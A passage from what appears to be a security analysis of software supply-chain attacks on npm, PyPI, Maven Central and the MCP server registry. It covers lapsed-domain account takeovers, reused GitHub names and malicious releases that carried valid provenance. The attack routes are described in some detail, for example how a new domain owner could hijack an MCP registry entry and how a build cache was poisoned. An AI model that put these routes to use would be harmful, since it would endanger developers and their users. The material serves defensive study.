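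JFrog repeated the exercise in May 2022 and found only 900 maintainers whose domains could be bought. They had rights to 3,210 packages, about 0.16% of all npm packages. The most popular package had around 670,000 downloads a week, and 2,817 of the packages had no other maintainer to notice an unexpected release.

Neither source explains the gap between 2,818 and 900, but there are several likely reasons:

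- The counts are eleven months apart, and domains expire and change hands all the time.
- Zahan and colleagues had reported their results to npm, which may have led some maintainers to update their accounts.
- JFrog left out domains that had expired but were still waiting for deletion.
- GoDaddy also sells domains on behalf of their current owners, so some of the 2,818 may never have lapsed.

JFrog withheld its list to protect the maintainers, so outsiders cannot check which of these reasons matters most.

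Both counts probably overstate the number of accounts an attacker could have taken over. A package's public record shows the email address the maintainer used when publishing it, and npm does not update the record if the maintainer later changes address. A developer who moved to Gmail in 2020 can therefore still appear under a domain that expired in 2021. The records also do not show who uses two-factor authentication. JFrog found that the field for this is always empty, whatever the account's setting.

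Both counts also miss the most dangerous cases, which are domains that an attacker has already bought, because those domains are no longer for sale. Zahan and colleagues suspect that their bulk search missed some lapsed domains as well. They infer this from its many false alarms, but that is weak evidence, since a search can produce false alarms without missing anything.

Nobody appears to have published a newer count for all of npm. The number may have fallen as more maintainers have turned on two-factor authentication, but the node-ipc account suggests it has not reached zero.

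### PyPI's domain checks

PyPI has better information than outside researchers because it knows each account's current email address. In April 2025 it checked all the domains in use, and it has since checked daily for changes using Domainr, a domain-status service. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI marks the addresses at that domain as unverified and stops sending password resets to them.

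By August 2025 PyPI had done this to more than 1,800 addresses. About 1,500 came from the first round in early June, so most of the total was a backlog that had built up over years. The total is not directly comparable with the npm counts, because it includes accounts with a second factor and accounts that own no packages.

PyPI also mentions a 30-day interval, which presumably means the daily job checks each domain about once a month. This should be often enough for a domain that goes through the usual stages, since the redemption period alone lasts 30 days. If a registrar releases domains faster, someone could re-register one between checks.

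PyPI says the system is not foolproof. It does not detect the transfer of a domain that never expired, because PyPI assumes the buyer and seller are cooperating. If a company closes and sells its domain along with its other assets, the buyer can receive password reset emails for former employees' accounts.

PyPI accounts with any activity since the start of 2024 have a second factor, so an attacker needs more than the domain to take them over. The main danger is to accounts that have been inactive since then, which are also the least likely to have an attentive owner. An attacker might still get into a protected account through the recovery procedure for people who lose their second factor. PyPI may ask for proof of ownership through other services, and an attacker who has used the same domain to take over the maintainer's accounts there could appear to be the real owner. PyPI advises maintainers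 to protect those accounts as well, and to add a second email address at a different, well-known domain.

### npm's checks and the gap that node-ipc exposed

npm's documentation, last edited in July 2024, describes a similar defense in which npm periodically checks for email domains that have expired or have invalid mail settings. If a domain has expired, npm turns off password resets for the account, and the user must log in or go through account recovery before setting a new password.

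A test from January 2022 shows how such a block can fail. The Hacker Blog's *"Zero-Days" Without Incident* describes how the security researcher Matthew Bryant looked for lapsed domains among the maintainers of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and their dependencies. One lapsed domain belonged to a maintainer of ajv-formats, which had about 5 million weekly installs and was a transitive dependency of the standard tool for building Angular web applications.

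Bryant bought the domain and requested a password reset, which npm refused. He then sent npm's support team a deliberately plain message asking them to lift the block, without giving any proof of identity. The team lifted it three days later. He reset the password and confirmed that he could manage the package, but published nothing. He later returned the account and the domain to the developer.

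GitHub, which owns npm, rejected Bryant's report because contacting support counted as social engineering, and added that it already had measures against the problem. But an attacker can also contact support. Bryant also suspected that the block was just npm no longer writing to an address that bounced, rather than a security measure. It is unclear whether npm has since tightened its support procedures.

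npm's documented check should have had many chances to flag the node-ipc account, because its email domain expired in January 2025 and stayed unregistered for most of the next 16 months. If the attacker did use a password reset, npm may never have checked the account, since the documentation gives no interval. npm may instead have blocked resets and then lifted the block automatically once the domain had working email again, or a member of the support staff may have lifted it, as in Bryant's test. npm could rule out most of these possibilities by publishing the relevant details from its logs.

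Two-factor authentication would have stopped an attacker who could only reset the password, but npm may not have required it for node-ipc. npm's documentation announces mandatory two-factor authentication for maintainers of packages with at least 1 million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. CSO Online counted almost 700,000 weekly downloads and 424 dependents for node-ipc, below both thresholds. Such thresholds also exclude small packages deep in a dependency tree. For example, a package as obscure as `retry-lite` could have 20 dependents, one of which is installed by millions of people.

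The other maintainers could have protected node-ipc themselves by requiring a second factor from everyone who publishes it, an option npm gives a package's owners. They could also have removed an account that had never published the package. This would have had no downside and would have worked even if the attacker had stolen the account's password. Snyk recommends removing inactive maintainers for this reason.

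### Why a re-registered domain looks healthy

Many domain checks test only whether a domain is currently active. A lapsed domain that someone else has bought passes these checks because it is registered, has valid mail settings and receives messages, just as it did under the original owner.

The check therefore stops flagging a domain once an attacker has registered it, which is when the danger is greatest. JFrog offers a free tool that scans a project's dependency tree and warns about maintainers whose domains are for sale or about to expire. Based on Ahl's dates, it should have flagged node-ipc throughout April 2026, but the warning would have disappeared on May 8, when the domain had a new owner.

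PyPI's approach partly avoids this problem because it records a lapse as it happens. Once an address becomes unverified, it should stay unverified after the domain is registered again, since the new owner cannot log in to verify it. But a domain that lapsed and was re-registered before April 2025 would have looked normal in PyPI's first checks. PyPI does not mention looking at earlier registrations.

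Finding those cases requires the domain's history. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), a study of domains that serve as package namespaces, uses two signs of re-registration: a change in the registration date given by RDAP, the public lookup service for domain records, and a gap of at least 80 days without a working DNS entry. Moving a domain from one registrar to another does not change its registration date, so ordinary transfers do not count as re-registrations.

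A package registry could check its own accounts for the first sign by comparing when an account published packages with when its email domain was registered. For example, atiertant was publishing packages in 2022, but the domain's current registration dates from 2026, so the domain must have been free for anyone to register at some point. Some matches would be innocent, since a maintainer might forget to renew a domain and then buy it back. The registry could therefore ask for another proof of identity before resetting the password on a matching account.

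The comparison would have to happen when someone requests the reset. The ctx attacker changed the password just 12 minutes after buying the domain, so a daily check would probably have come too late.

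## Server names, repositories and endpoints that change owner

Someone who registers a lapsed domain can sometimes take over a server's identity or address, as well as reset a maintainer's password. Many catalogs use a domain or a GitHub account name as that identity or address. A listing shows who controlled the name on one day, and often nothing updates it when someone else takes control.

Suppose the developer of `harbor-tides` owns the domain `tidewatch.example`. The official MCP registry writes domains in reverse, so the server's registered name is `example.tidewatch/harbor-tides`. The developer also runs a remote version at `https://mcp.tidewatch.example`. If the domain lapses, the registry entry stays, and the next buyer of the domain gains control of both the server name and the remote address.

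### Checking once, with an expiry date, or at every use

*Zombies in Alternate Realities* uses "zombie" for a link that still counts as valid after the domain ownership behind it has ended. The study compares systems that check ownership at different times:

| When the system checks | Example | After the domain lapses | Zombie share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Maven Central, a public registry for Java packages | The link stays valid permanently | 15% |
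| Once | Older links in ENS, which gives cryptocurrency wallets readable names | The link stays valid until a new owner replaces it | 24% |
| Once, with an expiry date | Website security certificates | The certificate works until it expires | 2.7% |
| At every use | Newer "gasless" links in ENS | The link stops working, typically within minutes | None |

The shares are not directly comparable because Maven Central's zombies have accumulated over about 20 years, whereas the certificate figure covers six months and only newly registered domains, which tend to be short-lived.

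The two kinds of ENS link are a fairer comparison because they belong to the same system. Since late 2025, more than 10,000 gasless links have stopped working after losing their DNS records, and all of them would have stayed valid under the older method. No owner has replaced an older link after it became a zombie.

An expiry date limits the damage even if nobody notices the problem. Most of the certificates in the study were valid for 90 days, and the median zombie certificate lasted 75 days. Certificate authorities can revoke certificates, but they revoked only 4.3% of the zombie certificates. Shorter lifetimes are therefore more dependable than revocation, and industry rules will cap them at 47 days by 2029.

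Checking at every use establishes only who controls the domain now, so a new owner passes legitimately. A user who trusted the developer of `harbor-tides` needs to know whether the same developer is still in charge. One solution is to require a second proof that doesn't transfer with the domain, such as a private key that the developer keeps. The study recommends this kind of separation and points out that Maven Central lacks it.

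### Maven Central's outdated namespaces

Maven Central derives a package's namespace from a domain. It verifies ownership through a DNS record when somebody claims the namespace, and does not routinely check again.

Past ownership of domains is not public, so the researchers used current registration dates, daily lists of active domains going back to 2021 and their own daily DNS lookups to estimate when each registration began and ended. They dated each namespace from its first published package, then checked whether the registration in force on that date had since ended.

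| Group | Namespaces |
|---|---|
| All domain-based namespaces, March 2026 | 31,853 |
| Zombies | 4,842 |
| Zombies with a known start date | 4,053 |
| New package versions appeared after the domain lapsed | 547 |
| Somebody had also registered the domain again | 290 |
| New versions appeared after that registration | 214 |

The 214 namespaces are the most worrying group, but the study does not show that an attacker published anything in them. There are three possible explanations:

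- The original developer let the domain lapse and later bought it back.
- The original developer kept publishing through the old account while somebody else owned the domain.
- The new domain owner took over the namespace, which requires a manual review by Maven Central's staff.

The study's figures make the second explanation plausible. For 257 of the 547 namespaces, nobody had re-registered the domain, so the new versions almost certainly came from someone with access to the old account. Many developers evidently keep publishing after they lose or give up a domain. The researchers say that comparing signing keys and package contents across versions would help identify real takeovers, but they have not done this yet.

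The total of 4,842 may be too low. The method cannot detect the sale of a domain that never expired, and it has poor data for many country domains, such as Germany's .de. The researchers have not yet tested their estimates against a domain registry's full records.

Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, said in January 2024 that it had disabled accounts associated with expired domains. The study found zombie namespaces with new versions as recent as 2026, so Sonatype either missed some accounts or did not repeat the process often enough.

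### How the official MCP registry checks ownership

To publish under a domain-based name, a developer creates a key pair and puts the public key on the domain. According to the MCP Registry documentation, the key can go in either a DNS text record or a file at a fixed address on the domain's website. At login, the developer's publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. A DNS record proves control of the domain and its subdomains, according to the MCP Registry code documentation, while a file covers only the domain itself.

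Developers can instead log in through GitHub, which gives them names beginning with `io.github.` and their username. To publish under an organization's name, they must be one of its owners. Ordinary members used to have this right, but the registry withdrew it to stop them from overwriting the organization's servers.

The registry therefore checks ownership whenever somebody logs in to publish, which is stricter than Maven Central. A developer who loses `tidewatch.example` can no longer log in under its name, and so should not be able to keep publishing for years. But reading an entry does not trigger a check, and entries do not expire, so people who install a server still rely on the check made when its entry was published.

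Old keys are a smaller weakness. The registry accepts any valid key it finds on the domain, and according to its documentation, developers should remove retired ones. A former employee who kept a private key could presumably still publish until somebody deletes the matching record. With GitHub login, the company can remove the person's owner role instead.

### What a new domain owner could do

There is no public report of anyone using a lapsed domain to take over a name in the MCP registry. The registry's rules nevertheless appear to let a new owner of `tidewatch.example` do the following:

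- **Publish a new version.** The new owner can put their own key on the domain and log in. A higher version number would normally become the "latest" version. So would a version string that does not follow the usual numbering format, under the Model Context Protocol versioning rules.
- **Point it to different code.** An npm package only has to repeat the server's registered name, and the new owner can write that into a package of their own. For remote servers there is no ownership check at all. MCP Registry's *Remote Servers* states that the registry does not verify control of the address.
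- **Hide earlier versions.** Anyone with permission to publish under a name can mark its versions as deprecated or deleted, according to MCP Registry's *Publisher-managed "deleted" support* (2026). Deleted versions disappear from ordinary listings. The new owner can also attach a message of up to 500 characters, which could direct users to another server.
- **Restore a withdrawn version.** The same change allows publishers to make a deleted version active again. If the original developer had withdrawn a release because of a security flaw, the new owner could bring it back.
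- **Answer at the old address.** The new owner can run a server at `https://mcp.tidewatch.example` without logging in to the registry.

Until November 2025, the registry required a remote server's address to match the domain in its name. *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* (joelverhagen, 2025) removed that rule, and the address now only has to be encrypted (HTTPS). This is convenient for developers who use a hosting company. The old rule would not have stopped the new owner of `tidewatch.example`, because their address would match.

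The new owner can't change the package or address in an existing entry, because published metadata is fixed apart from its status. Owning the domain alone doesn't give them the original npm package either. Ana, who starts `harbor-tides` with npx, is therefore safe from a change in the MCP Registry, because npx never consults it. People who find the server later through a catalog are at risk. The MCP Registry guide for aggregators suggests copying new data about once an hour, so a hostile version could spread to many catalogs on the day it is published.

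Users of the remote version are worse off. Their hosts would connect to the same address as before, and the new owner could obtain a valid security certificate for it. The hosts would then send their tool calls, and any access key stored in the configuration, to the new owner's server. This takeover requires the least work and leaves no trace in the registry.

Without the domain, the original developer cannot log in to the registry to mark the entry as deprecated or post a warning. They would have to ask the registry's moderators for help.

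The first wave of such lapses may be starting now. In Maven Central, domains were most likely to lapse at their first annual renewal. Zombie namespaces also tended to start on new domains, with a median of 123 days from registering the domain to publishing the first package, compared with 1,169 days for other namespaces. The MCP registry opened in September 2025. If a developer bought a domain that month for a new server and did not renew it after a year, a stranger could typically register it from about the end of November 2026.

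### Plans to check ownership again

An MCP Registry FAQ written before the launch describes daily checks of DNS records "to catch domain transfers". If a check failed, the registry would block publishing and show warnings on older entries. The FAQ also says the registry tracks the permanent ID numbers of GitHub repositories so it can detect transfers.

In *feat*, the contributor aphansal123 (2025) drafted code in August for the daily checks, which would have run at 2 a.m. and sent an alert after three consecutive failures. The registry's current documentation describes no such job and no rule for revoking a name when its domain changes owner. MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* provides for removing malware, spam and servers that do not work, but a working server with a new owner fits none of these categories.

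As with maintainers' email domains, daily checks would help only if the registry recorded failures, because a new owner could publish a valid key and pass the next check.

Another proposal would let hosts make the check themselves. In *Trust at first contact for MCP*, a feature request from September 2025, nembal points out that the registry's one-time proof does not show who controls a server's address later. The developer would publish the server's address and a public key in DNS. A host would then send the server a random challenge, and the server would sign it with the matching private key.

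A new domain owner could replace the key as well, and the challenge would succeed. The scheme therefore protects users only if the registry or the host stores the earlier key and treats a new one as a warning. Developers also replace keys for good reasons, so someone would still have to find out why the key changed.

*MCP DNS Discovery* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a DNS record that gives an MCP server's address and cryptographic identity. This may eventually become a common format for this information, but the document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal for an internet standard that may never be adopted, and it expires in January 2027.

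One can reasonably argue against revoking names automatically, because companies sell products along with their domains, and the buyer then has a legitimate claim to the server's name. The early FAQ treats control of the domain as the normal way to transfer a name. Automatic revocation would also take names from developers who missed a renewal by a few days. Pausing new versions until somebody confirms the transfer would protect users and do less harm to legitimate owners than permanent revocation.

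### Abandoned and renamed GitHub accounts

GitHub account names can change hands much as domains do, except that they are free. Li and Gao looked for servers exposed to this risk in four marketplaces that link to code hosted elsewhere. They collected the data in June and July 2025, when 52,102 of the 52,539 servers in these marketplaces were on GitHub.

The study found 1,379 links that returned a "not found" error. A check with GitHub showed that the owner's account no longer existed for 212 of them, so an attacker might be able to register the name and create a repository at the old address, making the listing's link work again.

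Li and Gao found another 304 servers whose developers had renamed their GitHub accounts. The old links still worked because GitHub redirects them to the new addresses, but the old account names were available to register. If someone registers one and creates a repository with the original repository's name, the redirect ends and visitors get the new owner's code.

| Marketplace | Renamed account, old name free | Dead link, account name free |
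|---|---|---|
| MCP Store | 155 | 5 |
| mcp.so | 98 | 111 |
| MCP Market | 50 | 95 |
| Pulse MCP | 1 | 1 |

The renamed accounts are probably more dangerous. A dead link gives users an error, so few people can be relying on it, but a redirected link still works and may have regular users who would notice nothing until the switch. A marketplace that only tests whether links work would miss the problem. MCP Store had very few dead links but the most redirected ones.

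In 139 of the renamed cases, the marketplace also listed a server with the same name under the developer's new account. Users then see two entries for one server and may choose the one an attacker could take over.

These numbers are counts of opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. Li and Gao did not try to register any of the accounts, so some of the opportunities may not be real. According to the GitHub documentation they cite, the name of a deleted account becomes available only after 90 days, so some names may still have been blocked. GitHub also permanently retires the addresses of some popular repositories when their owners rename or delete the account, but this probably protects few of these servers because most MCP servers have little traffic. The marketplaces may also have corrected some links since 2025.

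Anyone who downloads the server's code from GitHub would get the attacker's copy, but anyone who installs the package from npm would not. Taking a GitHub name does not by itself give the attacker access to the npm account.

The official registry may have a related weakness. When publishers log in with GitHub, the registry grants them server names based on their username, so someone who registers an abandoned username might be able to publish new versions of the previous holder's servers. Checking permanent account numbers would prevent this, but the login documentation does not mention such a check. Nobody has reported testing whether this kind of takeover works.

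### Servers whose repositories disappear

Kraishan's August 2026 census of the official registry found 2,548 dead repositories, or 14.8% of the servers with a usable GitHub address. The share of dead links in the marketplaces Li and Gao studied was 2.6%. The registry had the higher rate even though it was less than a year old.

GitHub returns the same error for private and deleted repositories, so some developers may have made their code private rather than deleted it. A listed address may also be wrong, because the registry keeps it as first published until the developer releases a new version to correct it.

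Kraishan did not check how many of the account names were free. If the share were the same as in Li and Gao's sample (212 of 1,379), about 390 servers would have free account names. This estimate is rough because the two catalogs have different publishers and the figures are a year apart.

A server can still work when its repository is missing, because the installer fetches the package from npm or PyPI, but users can't inspect the public source code. A stranger who later recreated the repository could fill it with harmless code unrelated to the package, or with installation instructions for a different package.

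### Servers that move to another host

Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's census with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registered name. Some moved more than once, for a total of 441 moves.

The 4.2% figure understates how often remote servers move, because many of the 8,900 servers run only on the user's machine and have no endpoint. Across the registry, 35.9% of version records have a remote address. If the same share holds for these servers, about 3,200 of them have an endpoint, and roughly 12% of those moved.

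Most of the moves are probably innocent, as Kraishan says. Developers often start on a free hosting service and later buy their own domain, change hosting companies or rename a product. Some may have moved their servers after November 2025 because the registry no longer required the address to match the server's name. Of the servers whose entries changed at all, half had their first change on the day they were published. That looks more like developers correcting mistakes than strangers taking over established servers.

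Kraishan found that servers whose descriptions or destinations had changed under the same identifiers had about three times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding. But this group includes every server with a rewritten description, and the comparison does not adjust for the amount of code, which was strongly associated with findings. The result is therefore weak evidence about endpoint moves and no evidence of takeovers.

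A host cannot distinguish an innocent move from a hostile one because in both cases the record shows a familiar name, a new version and a new address. The protocol does not notify hosts of the change. The user would have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as an announcement on the developer's website, but that website may have changed hands along with the domain.

Kraishan recommends that hosts remember a server's address and ask the user again before accepting a different one. At the rate in the census, a person with five remote servers might be asked about once a year. This is a small burden, but people who nearly always see harmless changes may learn to approve them without checking.

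Remembering a server's address doesn't help when the domain changes owner, because the address stays the same. A host or catalog could apply the date comparison used for maintainers' email domains and flag any server whose domain registration is newer than its first listing. The MCP registry publishes listing dates and public domain records usually give registration dates, so researchers could already count such servers without contacting any of them.

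## Malicious releases of trusted packages and the limits of provenance

A malicious release of a trusted package is a new version with harmful code, published under a name that people already rely on. The user has the right name and registry, so checks for mistaken names or lapsed domains may find nothing wrong. Package registries partly address this with provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. But several malicious releases in 2026, including one of an MCP server, had valid provenance.

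### Three routes to a malicious release

- **Hostile author.** The person who controls the package adds the harmful code. Nobody steals anything.
- **Stolen publishing account.** An attacker gets a maintainer's login or publishing token (a password for programs) and uploads a release. The node-ipc attack was probably of this kind.
- **Subverted build process.** Many projects let an automated service, such as GitHub Actions, test, build and publish their packages. An attacker who gets code into that process can make it publish a malicious release or hand over its credentials.

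What users should do after a malicious release depends on how it happened. If the author is hostile, users should stop using all of that author's packages. If an attacker stole an account, the project can be trustworthy again once it recovers the account. If an attacker subverted the build, the project also has to repair it.

### postmark-mcp and its hostile author

The npm package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the developer had copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server from GitHub. Postmark had never published that server on npm, so the name was available.

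Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version of postmark-mcp to September 15, 2025. Version 1.0.16 followed on September 17, according to The Hacker News (2025). It added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address at giftshop.club. The developer deleted the package after Koi asked about it, and it was gone from npm by September 25. The malicious versions were therefore available for about eight days, and installed copies kept forwarding email after that.

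The emails could have contained password resets, invoices or anything else that an assistant sends. The number of victims is unclear. Koi estimates that about 300 organizations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but admits that this is guesswork. The estimate assumes that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads it reports were in active use.

The package had only 1,643 downloads in total, so Koi's weekly figure covers nearly all of them. Many may have been automated. Eriksen estimated in the Aikido study that scanners and mirrors download each new npm release 60 to 100 times. If the developer published all 19 versions from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, there would have been 1,140 to 1,900 automated downloads, so the number of real victims could be very small.

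Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work before its author released a malicious version. But by Snyk's dates, developers had only two days to adopt it. Most of the package's credibility must have come from Postmark's name, and users could have checked whether the package was Postmark's in the company's documentation, which did not list it.

### The npm compromises of September 2025

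On September 8, 2025, at around 13:00 UTC, an attacker started publishing malicious versions of packages belonging to Josh Junon (qix on npm). fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* (2025) reproduces Junon's explanation that the attack began with a convincing email about resetting two-factor authentication. The email came from npmjs.help, a domain that imitates npm's (Node.js Security, 2025).

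Two-factor authentication strongly protects an account against someone who has only bought a lapsed email domain, but a fake login page can collect the one-time code along with the password. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub therefore promised to replace these codes with FIDO, a standard for security keys that respond only to the genuine website.

The attacker published malicious versions of 18 packages, including debug, chalk and ansi-styles, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* says the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours.

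Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* found that these packages were indirect dependencies of the official MCP TypeScript SDK, so any server built with the SDK could have fetched them when a host ran npx. The attacker had published patch releases, which even a narrow range such as `~1.2.3` accepts. Stacklok, which makes software for running MCP servers in containers, says a quick scan found a "significant percentage" of npm-based servers at risk, but it gives no number.

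The malicious code probably did almost no harm to tool servers. It was written to redirect cryptocurrency payments to the attacker and worked only in web browsers, whereas JavaScript tool servers run in Node.js. OSV's *debug@4.4.2 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025) states that servers and command-line programs were not affected.

Stacklok's conclusion that the attack "reached deep into the MCP ecosystem" fairly describes the attacker's access. The attacker could have run code on the machine of anyone whose launcher rebuilt a dependency tree in those two hours. A different payload could have taken the user's SSH keys and the server's credentials.

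Such a payload arrived within a week. On September 14, GitHub received a report of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that ran from install scripts and searched infected machines for many kinds of secrets. When it found an npm token, it could publish itself in the victim's packages. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

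### LiteLLM and its compromised security scanner

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that gives programs one interface to many language models. In March 2026, attackers reached it through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran during its automated builds. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe three weaknesses that made this possible:

- The project had not pinned Trivy, so its build fetched a compromised version.
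- All build steps ran in one shared environment.
- The credentials for publishing to PyPI were in that environment and did not expire.

As far as the company can tell, the compromised scanner read the credentials during a scan. The attackers then uploaded two malicious releases directly to PyPI, without using LiteLLM's build. They therefore combined two routes, getting in through the build and publishing with a stolen credential.

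Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and 1.82.8 soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain the company did not own.

LiteLLM says the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says they were quarantined 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. The longer time is almost certainly right, because PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every installation fetched a malicious version.

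PyPI concludes from the same figures that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. This is unusually direct evidence of how many installations a short attack can reach, although, like other download figures, it is not a count of victims.

LiteLLM lists MCP servers among the software that may have pulled in the malicious versions as a transitive dependency, but it does not name any such server or estimate how many there were. Users of its official Docker image were safe because that image pins its dependencies.

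The first user report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload, and PyPI acted on it 72 minutes later. A one-day minimum release age would have blocked both versions.

A more recent attack on AI software hit two registries at once. On September 23, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised an npm plugin and a PyPI package of MemOS, which gives language models and AI agents a memory. Both packages installed programs that stole developers' secrets. A company that delayed or screened only its npm packages would have remained exposed through PyPI.

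### How trusted publishing and provenance work

The LiteLLM attackers needed a credential that was still valid after they had copied it. Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored password or token by letting a registry accept a release based on the build that produced it. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source repository and build process produced a package. Trusted publishing controls who may upload a release, while the attestation gives others a record they can check.

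Suppose the author of `retry-lite` publishes from GitHub Actions. The two systems work together as follows:

1. The author tells npm that a particular workflow in the `retry-lite` repository may publish the package. A workflow is a file of instructions for an automated build.
2. When the author starts a release, GitHub runs the workflow and gives it an identity token that soon expires. The token, which uses a standard called OIDC, names the repository, the workflow and the branch. GitHub signs it.
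3. The workflow builds the package and presents its token to Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate for the identity in the token.
4. The workflow signs the attestation, which binds the hash of the package to the repository, the commit (the exact state of the source code), the workflow and the type of build machine. Sigstore records it in a public log.
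5. The workflow sends the package to npm with an identity token. npm checks GitHub's signature, compares the token with the author's settings and accepts the release.

No person signs anything in this process. The signature belongs to the build job, and it is valid whenever the job's token is genuine.

Anyone can check the attestation. The verifier computes the hash of the downloaded package, confirms that it matches the signed one, and reads which repository and workflow produced the package. If a single byte of the package has changed since the build, the hashes differ.

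The check does not show whether the code in the commit is harmless or whether the maintainer wrote it. It also covers only one package at a time, so an attestation for `harbor-tides` is no evidence about `tide-client` or `retry-lite`, which need their own attestations.

### Valid attestations in the Mini Shai-Hulud attacks

An attack on May 11, 2026 showed that provenance does not prove a package is safe. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries for web applications. Linsley (2026) explains in *Postmortem* that the attacker did not steal any npm tokens. TanStack used trusted publishing, so there was no permanent token to steal.

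The attacker took over the build instead. SLSA (2026) describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project from outside. One of TanStack's workflows ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code put altered files into a cache, a store of reusable files that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, the altered files read its identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish.

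All 84 versions had valid attestations, which accurately named the expected repository, release workflow and type of build machine. A user who checked that the packages came from TanStack's usual workflow would have accepted them all.

An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 minutes, but the malware continued to spread. According to VentureBeat, the security company Mend counted 172 affected packages and 403 malicious versions published on npm and PyPI within 48 hours. Some of the packages were in the namespace of the AI company Mistral. VentureBeat also repeats a figure of 518 million affected downloads, but this is the packages' cumulative download count and doesn't measure how many people installed the malicious versions.

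The campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, was still active in late summer. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported on August 28 that attackers had published ten malicious versions of another JavaScript tool, again all with valid provenance.

### GHAPPIER, an MCP server built from an attacker's commit

The most relevant case for tool servers is `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, an npm package for an MCP server. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, which named the malware GHAPPIER.

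On September 9, 2026, an intruder used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. The intruder could already change the project's main branch, and edited three lines so that any change to that branch would start a release. Fourteen minutes later, the intruder made another edit that let the workflow publish without a person present. The first malicious version, 0.2.20, would not install. The second, 0.2.21, was the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

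GitHub Actions built 0.2.21 in the normal way, and npm accepted it through trusted publishing. Its attestation correctly identifies the attacker's commit, and the package would have passed `npm audit signatures`, npm's command for checking signatures and attestations. CloudSEK explains that provenance shows where a package was built but not whether its source code can be trusted.

TanStack's attacker had to break into the release process, whereas this one only had to edit the source. Under trusted publishing, anyone who can change both the code and the release workflow may be able to publish the package without the maintainer's npm password or second factor.

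The malicious code was one line in a 99 KB file. It ran when the server started, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. It eventually gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

The attack may not have succeeded anywhere. A launcher that rebuilds its dependency tree every 48 hours would have had about a 1% chance of fetching 0.2.21, and CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organization. When CloudSEK published its report on September 20, eleven days after the attack, the maintainer had not issued a warning. Two public databases, OSV and GitHub's, also had no entry for the attack, so a tool that relied on them would have missed the malicious version.

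CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker got access. It suspects that a malicious editor extension or package had infected a developer's computer. Other researchers attribute a related campaign to North Korea, but CloudSEK's own check did not confirm this.

### Trusted publishers tied to reusable repository names

Trusted publishing depends on the registry recognizing the right repository. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm did this and named it SlugFest. npm identified the repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

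Suppose the npm package `retry-lite` has the GitHub repository `saltmarsh/retry-lite` as its trusted publisher, and the author abandons the account name `saltmarsh`. A stranger could claim the name, create a repository with a matching workflow and publish a new version of `retry-lite`. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that more than 1,500 packages could be taken over this way.

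For these packages, taking over an abandoned GitHub name was enough to gain rights on npm, which is not usually the case. The attestation would also have looked right to anyone who checked only the repository's name, because the attacker's repository had the expected name.

The affected packages were mostly obscure. Together they had been downloaded more than 10 million times over their lifetimes, an average of about 6,700 downloads each. No one has reported an attacker using the flaw. Bloom says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the packages, but that package was exposed to takeover and not necessarily malicious.

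GitHub released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that unvalidated permissions for a trusted publisher now expire after 48 hours. Presumably nobody has used these permissions yet, and npm may have only a name for them and no ID number to compare.

### What provenance still rules out

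Provenance is a good way to detect releases uploaded from outside a project's usual build. An attacker with a stolen npm password can publish any file, but cannot get an attestation from the project's workflow without also compromising that workflow.

| Release | How it reached the registry | What a check of the attestation would show |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | The hostile author uploaded it | No link to Postmark's repository |
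| debug, September 2025 | Upload from a phished account | No attestation from the project's workflow |
| LiteLLM | Upload with a stolen token | No attestation from the project's workflow |
| TanStack | The project's release workflow, with altered files | Nothing wrong |
| dforge-mcp | The project's release workflow, from an attacker's commit | Nothing wrong, except an unfamiliar commit |
| A package exposed to SlugFest | A new repository under the old name | Nothing wrong, if the check compares only names |

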